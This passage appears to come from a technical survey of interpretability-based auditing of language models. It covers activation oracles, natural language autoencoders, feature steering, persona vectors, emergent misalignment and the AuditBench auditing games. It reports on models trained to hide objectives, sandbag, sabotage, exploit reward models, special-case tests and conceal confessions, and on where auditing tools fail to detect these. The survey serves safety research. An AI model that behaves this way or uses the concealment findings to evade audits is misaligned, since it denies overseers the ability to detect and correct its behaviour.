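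Answers can also come from the oracle's existing knowledge. An ordinary copy of the Chinese model Qwen, given the text of the conversation, did about as well on politically sensitive topics as the oracle did from the activations. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a shorter account of the method, adds that an oracle might infer things the studied model never inferred. For example, the model might have represented several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and the oracle might infer it from those facts.

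There is some evidence that oracles read more than the text. Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, then recorded activations on prompts that gave only a person's name. The oracles came from models that had never learned these facts. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions about these people correctly, compared with about 5% before oracle training.

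Jakkli and colleagues also found about half of the answers in one test too vague to be useful. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made the answers more specific by training on questions about what a model would go on to write. They chose questions that were hard to answer from the text so far. The improved oracles still hallucinate frequently, but some apparent failures come from how researchers score the answers. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle's yes-or-no answers were no better than guessing because it strongly tended to answer "No". But the probability it gave to "Yes" was higher for a sycophantic case than for a non-sycophantic one in 83% of comparisons.

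A simple way to filter out mistakes is to ask the oracle the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On Taboo, Bauer and colleagues found that this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases with an answer. The filter would not help with a mistake the oracle makes consistently. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, 10 and 12 came up for every problem, including one whose answer was −8369.

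An oracle can also miss a trait that its starting model already had. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained one oracle on a small model with a preference for Italian food and another on a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle rarely detected its own starting model's quirk, but it found the other quirk about as well as an oracle trained on a normal model did. They argue that the oracle learns to ignore the quirk because it affects activations throughout training but no training answer mentions it. An auditor therefore needs a version of the model from before it acquired the trait, which may not exist if the trait arose in pretraining.

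### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that doesn't require a question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes a single activation h and writes a few paragraphs of text z, called an explanation. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared error, as for an SAE:

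L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the reconstructor's output. If it is close to h, the explanation must contain much of the information in the activation.

A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin training with a warm start. They cut passages at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbaliser learns to produce this description from the activation at the last token before the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description.

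In the next stage, the verbaliser writes explanations of many activations, and reinforcement learning makes those with a low reconstruction error more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to predict the original activations from the same explanations. A penalty for moving too far from the starting point helps keep the text readable.

The researchers measure progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

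FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄. If that error is 0.5 and the NLA's is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

The loss doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even to mean what they appear to mean, so the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

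Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Results from an independent version of the method, reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), fit this argument. The explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better than the explanations at classifying the same activations.

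A higher FVE doesn't always make an NLA more useful either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. Early in training, the explanations got better at revealing how the model solved mathematics problems, but they later got worse even though reconstruction kept improving.

The same researchers provide good evidence that NLA explanations can reveal knowledge a model has trouble reporting. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period a book was written in, or an essay writer's native language. With nearly every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text.

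### Changing a rhyme by editing the explanation

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the explanation mentioned a rabbit, and the model usually ended that line with "rabbit".

The researchers then replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text). Adding a scaled copy of this difference to the model's activation at the line break made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings.

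The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The result is reasonable evidence that the activation influenced the rhyme. But the edit also added the word "mouse", so it might only have made that word more likely, regardless of what the model had planned.

A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered in a random direction, although the edit contained no instruction to do so. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not replicate the experiment through Anthropic's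 public interface.

### Why Claude replied in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes a case where a depressed user wrote in English at 3am, with a glass of vodka and their mother asleep in the next room, and Claude replied in Russian. An obvious guess is that the mention of vodka caused the switch.

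The NLA explanations suggested that the word "vodka" did not cause the model to answer in Russian, because even before the word appeared, they described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

A count of the language names in the verbaliser's explanations checked whether it was just mentioning foreign languages at random. The count covered five conversations in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively. The name of the language the model was about to use appeared persistently, well before the switch, while the others hardly appeared.

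The researchers suspected faulty fine-tuning data because the signal was so persistent and began before any reasonable clue. If someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but left the answer in Russian, a model could learn to look for hints of the user's "real" language. The researchers later found training examples of exactly this kind.

Finding the faulty examples is the strongest confirmation because it does not depend on the NLA being right, though retraining without them would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour. It is less certain that the model had a belief about the user. The model might only have been preparing to answer in Russian, and counting mentions of "Russian" can't distinguish between these possibilities.

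An activation oracle would probably have been less helpful here, because nobody would have thought to ask about the user's first language. If an auditor had asked whether the user was Russian, the oracle could have answered yes based on the question alone.

### Which claims to trust

NLAs often confabulate, producing false details that sound plausible. One explanation of the couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such line. Another explanation, of a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

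Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims from many explanations and check them against the original text. Broad claims about the subject were true more often than claims about details such as names and quotations. True claims were also more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to determine whether a particular claim was true.

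These results suggest that auditors should look for themes in the explanations, give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and check what they can against the conversation. They should then test any important finding with another method.

The researchers applied these rules to a case in which they rigged a calculator tool to return 492 instead of 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the number, so they concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. The explanations also suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and an attribution graph confirmed this.

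Repetition can be misleading when the verbaliser uses a word often regardless of which model it is explaining. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran NLAs on 20 Taboo models for each of four original models. The word "book" came up often for all of them, so it was poor evidence of the secret word. An auditor should therefore check whether a suspicious theme also appears in explanations of a model without the trait.

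Extra training can reduce confabulation. In a short final phase of training, Bazzani and Mossing had another model check explanations against the text, and added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but the explanations became vague when they did this throughout training.

All these checks apply to claims about the text the model read. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, and the verbaliser could be more or less accurate on them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) recommends assessing each claim separately instead of accepting the whole explanation because the reconstruction is good.

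### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also gave the verbaliser the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's. For most of the Taboo models, some explanations contained the secret word. The word appeared most often at positions before the user's message, where the activations are the same whatever the user asks. An auditor could therefore sometimes find a trait without first finding a prompt that elicits it.

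The NLAs made for the original models worked on lightly fine-tuned versions without retraining, although reconstruction got clearly worse for the Taboo versions of Llama 3.3 70B. An NLA for Qwen2.5 failed on a coding version of the model, which had been trained on trillions of additional tokens. The method may therefore be least reliable when fine-tuning has changed a model the most.

On the models trained on harmful advice, the researchers compared four methods using the same grading scale from 1 to 5:

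| Method | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Black-box agent with up to five prompts | 1.80 |

The NLA lost points partly because of its writing style. Its explanations usually opened by describing a genre, such as a blog post, and mentioned financial advice only in passing. The agent reading them took the recurring genre labels to be the main finding.

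### The audit of the model that pleases reward models

The most demanding test of NLAs used the original version of this model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, question the model and investigate it with different sets of tools. Finding the chocolate alone did not count as success, because the agent had to discover that the model had learned about documented biases in reward models and was exploiting them.

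In earlier experiments, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model but failed with one trained on a corpus without the invented Oxford study. The first SAE may therefore have mainly helped agents search the training data. To rule this out, the researchers trained both the NLA and a new SAE only on general data.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the model's training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found explanations that attributed the chocolate to known reward-model biases. Such explanations were most common at the assistant marker.

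Whether the NLA helped depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search only the pretraining data, which included the invented documents, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no additional benefit. When they could also search the fine-tuning data, they did worse because they assumed the problem came from fine-tuning and looked mainly there. In that case, the NLA helped. It did not significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found in any experiment, but mainly helped them see what the habits had in common.

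The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the Oxford study. An explanation that names the study might come partly from that knowledge rather than from the activation. This is less of a problem for an audit, because the knowledge came from the audited model. The verbaliser's ability to report the trait is more surprising, since oracles trained on a model with a quirk tend to miss that quirk. One possible reason is that about 95% of the NLA's training text resembled pretraining data. The reward-model features are active mainly in conversations, so the verbaliser would not have learned to treat them as a constant background.

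Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA just before the middle of the network because Lindsey and colleagues had already found the reward-model features there. Most auditors would lack this information. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the network produced text about individual biases but not about reward models, so an auditor using one could easily have missed the goal.

Training NLAs at several layers would reduce this risk, but it takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning at a single layer of Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Bazzani and Mossing's improved NLA for Qwen3-8B reads 28 layers at once, which helped it find some secret words that were clearer in earlier layers. But it learns to reconstruct only one layer, so training may not reward it for describing information from the others.

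## Testing whether a feature drives the behaviour

An active feature is a possible cause of the behaviour that still needs testing, because it may instead reflect the topic, the user's words or a trait the model had before fine-tuning. Even a feature that fine-tuning strengthened may not have caused the new behaviour.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, selected about 30 of the features that had changed most in each of four models that fine-tuning had made broadly malicious. Most of these features had labels suggesting a link to the malice. When they artificially activated the features in well-behaved models, only 20% of the features produced malicious answers, and the size of a feature's change did not predict whether it would.

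### Adding, removing and patching a direction

To test a feature, an auditor changes it inside the model and sees whether the behaviour changes. Let h be the activation at some layer and d the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Steering adds the direction at a chosen strength α, usually at every token:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The same α can be small relative to one model's activations and large relative to another's. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports average activation lengths of about 1,577 in a small Qwen model and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. An α of 30 would barely affect the Qwen model, but in Llama it would be almost as long as the average activation.

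Ablation by projection removes however much of the direction is present:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

In the earlier SAE example, the activation h is (5, 4) and the chocolate direction d is (0.6, 0.8). Since h · d = 6.2, the auditor subtracts 6.2d = (3.72, 4.96), leaving (1.28, −0.96). The chocolate feature's strength was only about 5. The other 1.2 came from the recipe feature, whose direction overlaps with chocolate's, so removing the chocolate direction also removes some of the recipe feature.

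Setting a direction to zero can also put the model in an unusual state, if its normal value isn't zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore define removal as resetting the direction to its average value over many prompts. This is called mean ablation, and h̄ is the average activation:

h′ = h − ((h − h̄) · d)d

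Activation patching, described earlier for whole parts of a model, can also copy a single direction from another run, whose activation is h_other:

h′ = h + ((h_other − h) · d)d

### Controls

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction disturbs it, so the auditor repeats the test with random directions of the same length. Even random directions reduced the variety of words in the output by about a third in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's tests. Vetter and colleagues used a stricter control, drawing random features from the same pool of most-changed features. At the best strength for each feature, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by label.

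Testing a single strength can be misleading. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature that seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI, judging by the passages that activated it most. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Strengthening the feature should have kept the rate high, but at a strength of 1,000 the rate fell to zero. At 500, the model dropped the disclaimer and wrote like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent.

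Coherence needs a separate check, because a model that writes nonsense also stops showing the trait. Common automatic checks look for repeated phrases and unusual output lengths, but in some of these experiments they flagged no degenerate text even where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

The auditor should also test unrelated behaviours, since *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) finds that steering changes them systematically. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features one at a time, and the model could still write recipes and explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, it produced sentences full of placeholder words. An auditor who measured only the suspected trait might have concluded that the suppression had successfully removed it.

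With thousands of features and a dozen strengths to try, some combination will probably seem to work by chance, so the auditor should write down a prediction before running the test. For the hummus recipe, the prediction might be that suppressing the reward-model feature will at least halve the mentions of chocolate in savoury recipes while keeping the recipes usable, and that random directions of the same length will not have this effect.

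### OpenAI's bad-advice experiment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) uses these methods to investigate why training on insecure code can make a model malicious in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect answers in one of eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset had about 6,000 examples and a matching control dataset of correct answers.

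Training on incorrect answers in any of these areas made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct ones did not. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on incorrect car advice listed robbing a bank first. The researchers scored each model on 44 prompts, using a language model to judge whether the answers showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

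They then trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base model underlying GPT-4o. For each feature, they measured how much its average activation on the 44 prompts increased after fine-tuning, averaged that increase over nine misaligned models, and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases.

Next they steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, and chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This left the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. Steering negatively with these features could also reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

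The most powerful of the ten features ranked only tenth by increase in activation, and the lowest-ranked was 573rd. The researchers called the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responded strongly to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that strengthening the feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. Asked for its one wish, the model chose unlimited control over everyone's lives. Suppressing the feature in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. It almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice, so other mechanisms probably contributed there.

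The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious character the model learned in pretraining, much like the explanation Marks and colleagues give for insecure code. To test this, Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on all the datasets of incorrect advice and got worse on almost all the correct ones. This explains why fine-tuning on bad advice would strengthen the feature, but it does not prove that the broad misalignment arose this way.

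### Early warning and re-alignment

The toxic persona feature could also provide an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on different mixtures of good and bad examples. Misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. But the feature became noticeably more active with 5% bad data, when the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Because each mixture was tested on a separate model, this doesn't show whether the feature would also become more active before misalignment appears during a single model's training.

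A model trained to cheat on programming tests provides better evidence. It also scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but the toxic persona feature was more active in it than in a model trained not to cheat. Further tests showed that the cheating model was more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight, so the feature's higher activity accompanied a real problem that the main evaluation missed.

Unlike most auditors, the researchers already knew what misbehaviour to look for and which prompts would elicit it. When they repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature came 58th and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor reading the top 100 labels might have noticed these features, but would still have needed suitable prompts to test whether they caused any harm.

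Further training on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to nearly zero. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature remained above the original level. Retraining can therefore lower the misalignment score on a broad evaluation while leaving part of the acquired behaviour in place.

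### Better ways to choose and test features

The original search covered only features that had become more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines those that had become less active. The feature whose activity fell most is normally most active at the assistant marker. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour had little effect when the researchers suppressed them in the original model. An auditor should therefore test the effect of changing a feature in both the original and fine-tuned models, and include features that became less active as well as those that became more active.

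Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked features by their estimated effect on an answer instead of by how much their activation changed. They estimated these effects with the gradient shortcut described earlier for circuits, using 35 pairs of good and bad answers that one misaligned model had given to the same prompts. More of the top 100 features in this ranking could increase or reduce misalignment than in the older ranking by activation change. The method also finds candidates without a reference model.

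A second model, which sometimes validated users' beliefs in an undesirable way, had the same top feature. The feature was associated with provocative, extreme language, and strengthening it increased both kinds of misbehaviour. So a feature can have a large effect on a trait without being specific to it.

Showing that a feature can cause a behaviour does not prove that fine-tuning relied on that feature. Vetter and colleagues repeated the persona-features analysis on four open models and found features in each that could induce or suppress misalignment. But the features that best induced it in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it from models fine-tuned on different subjects.

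Intervening during training can test what fine-tuning relies on. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identified a small set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. Projecting out these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out the same number of random directions had no effect. However, projecting out the identified directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the drop to zero may partly reflect a general failure to learn from that data.

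### Persona vectors

An auditor who already suspects a particular trait can build a direction for it without an SAE. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 under the name persona vectors. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes a typical version. The researchers write five pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other its opposite, and have the model answer 20 questions under them. A judging model keeps only answers that are coherent and show the intended trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, average the activations over each answer's tokens and take the difference between the two sets:

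v = average h for answers with the trait − average h for answers without it

The two sets contain different words, so v may partly reflect vocabulary. Nadaf avoided this by having the model read the same answers twice, once after instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once after instructions describing the speaker as cautious.

To measure how far fine-tuning moved a model towards the trait, the auditor projects the change in its average activation onto v:

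movement = (h̄_ft − h̄_ref) · v / ‖v‖

According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the original work on persona vectors showed that they predict and control the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. Later results suggest that their accuracy depends on the trait. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) scores how well such directions separate answers with a property from answers without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The impoliteness direction scored 0.98 at detecting contempt, but the sycophancy direction scored only 0.57 at detecting whether an answer pushed back against the user.

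Fine-tuning also shifts models in a common direction, whatever it teaches them. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of one Qwen model, each fine-tuned for a different trait. The common direction made up about half of each model's shift. After the researchers removed it, models with opposite traits were no more opposed in activation space than random pairs. An auditor should therefore compare the audited model's shift with that of a model fine-tuned on harmless data.

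Persona vectors can also flag training data for inspection. The auditor runs each training answer and the reference model's own answer to the same prompt through the reference model, and projects both onto v. The auditor can then start with the training answers that lie much further along v than the model's own.

But text that activates a trait's direction does not always teach the trait. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated their misalignment features. Many of the top documents were about villains and domination. Training on each feature's top 1,000 documents strengthened the feature in 21 of 23 cases. However, when the researchers turned similar documents into conversations that kept the human authors' content and tone, training on those conversations produced almost no coherent misalignment. When a language model wrote the conversations from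 the same material, training on them led to misalignment in up to 11% of answers. Strong activation is therefore a reason to read a document, but it is not enough to predict what a model will learn from it.

### How an intervention can mislead

Steering can produce behaviour that a model never shows on its own. Zeng and colleagues tested persona vectors for 53 traits and classed 28 of them as steerable in Qwen3-8B, meaning that the model showed the trait weakly or not at all by default and more strongly when steered. The largest increases across the two models they tested were in hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) lists deception and power-seeking among the easiest behaviours to induce.

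Such directions may also long predate fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that they form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model. Making a model deceive by strengthening a deception feature is therefore very weak evidence that fine-tuning made it deceptive. It is much more informative if the audited model already deceives people and suppressing the feature stops the deception.

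Steered answers are also a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steers models with the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. The harmful answers this produced were more actionable than those from models misaligned by fine-tuning. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, steering with the strongest feature made 62% of one model's answers misaligned, while fine-tuning never made more than 35% misaligned.

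A less obvious problem is that patching along a single direction can change the output through a pathway that the model was not using. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is −1 for prompt A and 1 for prompt B but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but the output would change if it were not. Replacing A's whole activation with B's therefore does not change the output. But if the auditor patches only along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), the formula adds (1, 1) to A's activation. The second number becomes 1, which changes the output.

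*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this in a real network on the task of naming who receives an object. Patching one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the MLP's entire activation slightly increased that preference. Removing the part of the direction that could not affect the output shrank the reduction to 13.5%.

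*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that the 2023 paper's definition of an illusion would also include a direction that the paper treats as genuine. The objection makes it harder to say which directions are illusory, but comparing a patch along one direction with a patch of the whole activation is still a check that takes little compute. Checking the size of the edit would not help, because a patch along one direction is never larger than the natural difference between the two runs, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out.

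Steering can also make a model's output describe faults the model does not have. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a jailbreak feature in a Gemma model trained on correct advice, its output described it as a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans. An auditor who didn't know how the model had been trained could have mistaken this for a confession. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering towards honesty can help auditing agents find planted traits, but the auditor still has to check any confession it produces. If the same steering produces the same confession in the reference model, the confession is weak evidence about fine-tuning. Otherwise, the auditor can look for the trait in the audited model's unsteered answers to new prompts.

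## Finding hidden behaviours with and without access to internals

Steering and patching test a suspicion the auditor already has. Researchers use auditing games to learn whether interpretability helps an auditor form the right suspicion. One group trains a trait into a model, and auditors who don't know the trait try to find it. Researchers judge a tool by comparing auditors who have it with auditors who don't. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls the difference the tool's uplift.

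### From human teams to auditing agents

Anthropic ran the first of these games in 2025, using the original version of the model that secretly pleases reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* credits the teams' reading of SAE features, but the teams had other techniques too, so the result is weak evidence of how much the features contributed. Auditors did much worse in the sandbagging games. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Introspection Adapters* that none of ten detection methods reliably identified the models that were underperforming on purpose.

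A human team can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Auditors also differ in skill, and there are too few experts for meaningful statistics. In July 2025 Anthropic therefore replaced the teams with auditing agents, which can play the same game repeatedly from scratch. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three of them.

The first, an investigator, could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Pooling would help even if no agent reasoned any better. If each attempt has a 13% chance of success, there is a 43% chance that at least one of four independent attempts will succeed. Something still has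 to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

The researchers found that interpretability and searching the training data were both key to winning the game, although the SAE helped only when they trained it on the model's own documents. They also developed the investigator on the same game they used to test it, so its success rate may overstate its ability.

The second agent writes behavioural evaluations for a trait that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its evaluation correctly separated models with the trait from models without it. The third holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many transcripts to pick them out.

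Most auditing games guarantee that there is something to find, so they can't measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. Five models is a small sample, and the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing.

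### How AuditBench hides a behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 model organisms for AuditBench, because testing a tool on only one can't show whether it works in general. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that plays PRISM-4, an assistant from an invented company, and has one of 14 behaviours. One model becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on. Another defends the dignity of inanimate objects. A third, when given an unsolvable programming problem, writes code that only returns the answers the tests expect.

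The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. For transcript distillation, they had a version of Claude act out the behaviour and trained the model on 3,000 of the resulting conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues report in the benchmark's announcement that, before any concealment training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained models on about 9%. Even 9% is surprising, since the transcript-trained models were trained only on examples of the behaviour, not descriptions of it.

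To make the models harder to audit, the researchers collected prompts that drew out confessions and had another model rewrite the answers so that they revealed nothing. The weaker concealment training was supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers. The stronger version used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from answers marked as good or bad, and marked the original confessions as bad. In the first release of the benchmark, KTO reduced confessions to about 2% or less. There are 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training.

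The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then names up to ten possible behaviours. It succeeds if a judging model finds the right one among them. This standard is lenient because the agent is not penalised for the other nine guesses being wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

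The agent can always chat with the model and write its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In 12 of the 13 set-ups it also gets one extra tool. Three of these are black-box techniques:

- Prefilling, in which the agent writes the first words of the model's answer.
- User sampling, in which the model writes the user's turn.
- Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of text that has no conversation markers.

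Each of the three also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, guided by a hint if the agent gives one, and the agent receives all the results at once. Another black-box tool provides summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditor that works from preset scenarios.

The five white-box tools are an SAE, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. One steering direction comes from the difference between an honest and a dishonest answer, and the other from the difference between openings that invite a confession and bland ones such as an offer to help.

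### What helped the agent

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (plain chat) | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Without scaffolding, the same techniques were no better than chatting with the model, so most of the benefit came from trying many varied inputs.

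The benefit also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% on those with the stronger. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. This is probably because document-trained models were trained on thousands of reports about PRISM-4's odd behaviour, so when an agent asks one to continue a document, it may write another such report. A model that acquired its odd behaviour through preference training would have no such reports to reproduce.

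The transcript-trained models with KTO concealment were the hardest group, with an average success rate of 22.2% across all tools. Nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than plain chat, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points. Neither access to internals nor clever prompting made much difference on these models.

### Where access to internals helped

The five white-box tools helped on average in only one of the four groups:

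| Behaviour planted with | Concealment training | Average change from plain chat, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 |
| Transcripts | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than 1 |
| Synthetic documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 |

Honesty steering pulls these averages down. In the first group, it scored 11 points below plain chat, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51%, which is 11 points above plain chat. Over all 56 models, those four averaged about three points above plain chat by the same calculation. Activation oracles and steering with confession openings did best, each beating plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours in the first group. The SAE and the logit lens gave little benefit in any group.

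The tools may look better on models with the weaker concealment training partly because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned them on such models. All 12 models used for tuning had the weaker training, and the researchers kept them in the final results. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, since half of the 12 were transcript-trained models, on which the white-box tools hardly helped.

The agent also had less control over some tools than others. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle each gave it one fixed report on the same 50 general questions. If the agent suspected something about cooking, for example, it could not look at the features active on a recipe. With a scaffolded tool, it could pass on its suspicion as a hint and get back a hundred results. AuditBench is good evidence that these particular readouts help an agent less than large-scale prompting does, but weaker evidence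 about an auditor who can go back and forth between prompts and internals, as in the successful audits with natural language autoencoders.

### Three behaviours, three outcomes

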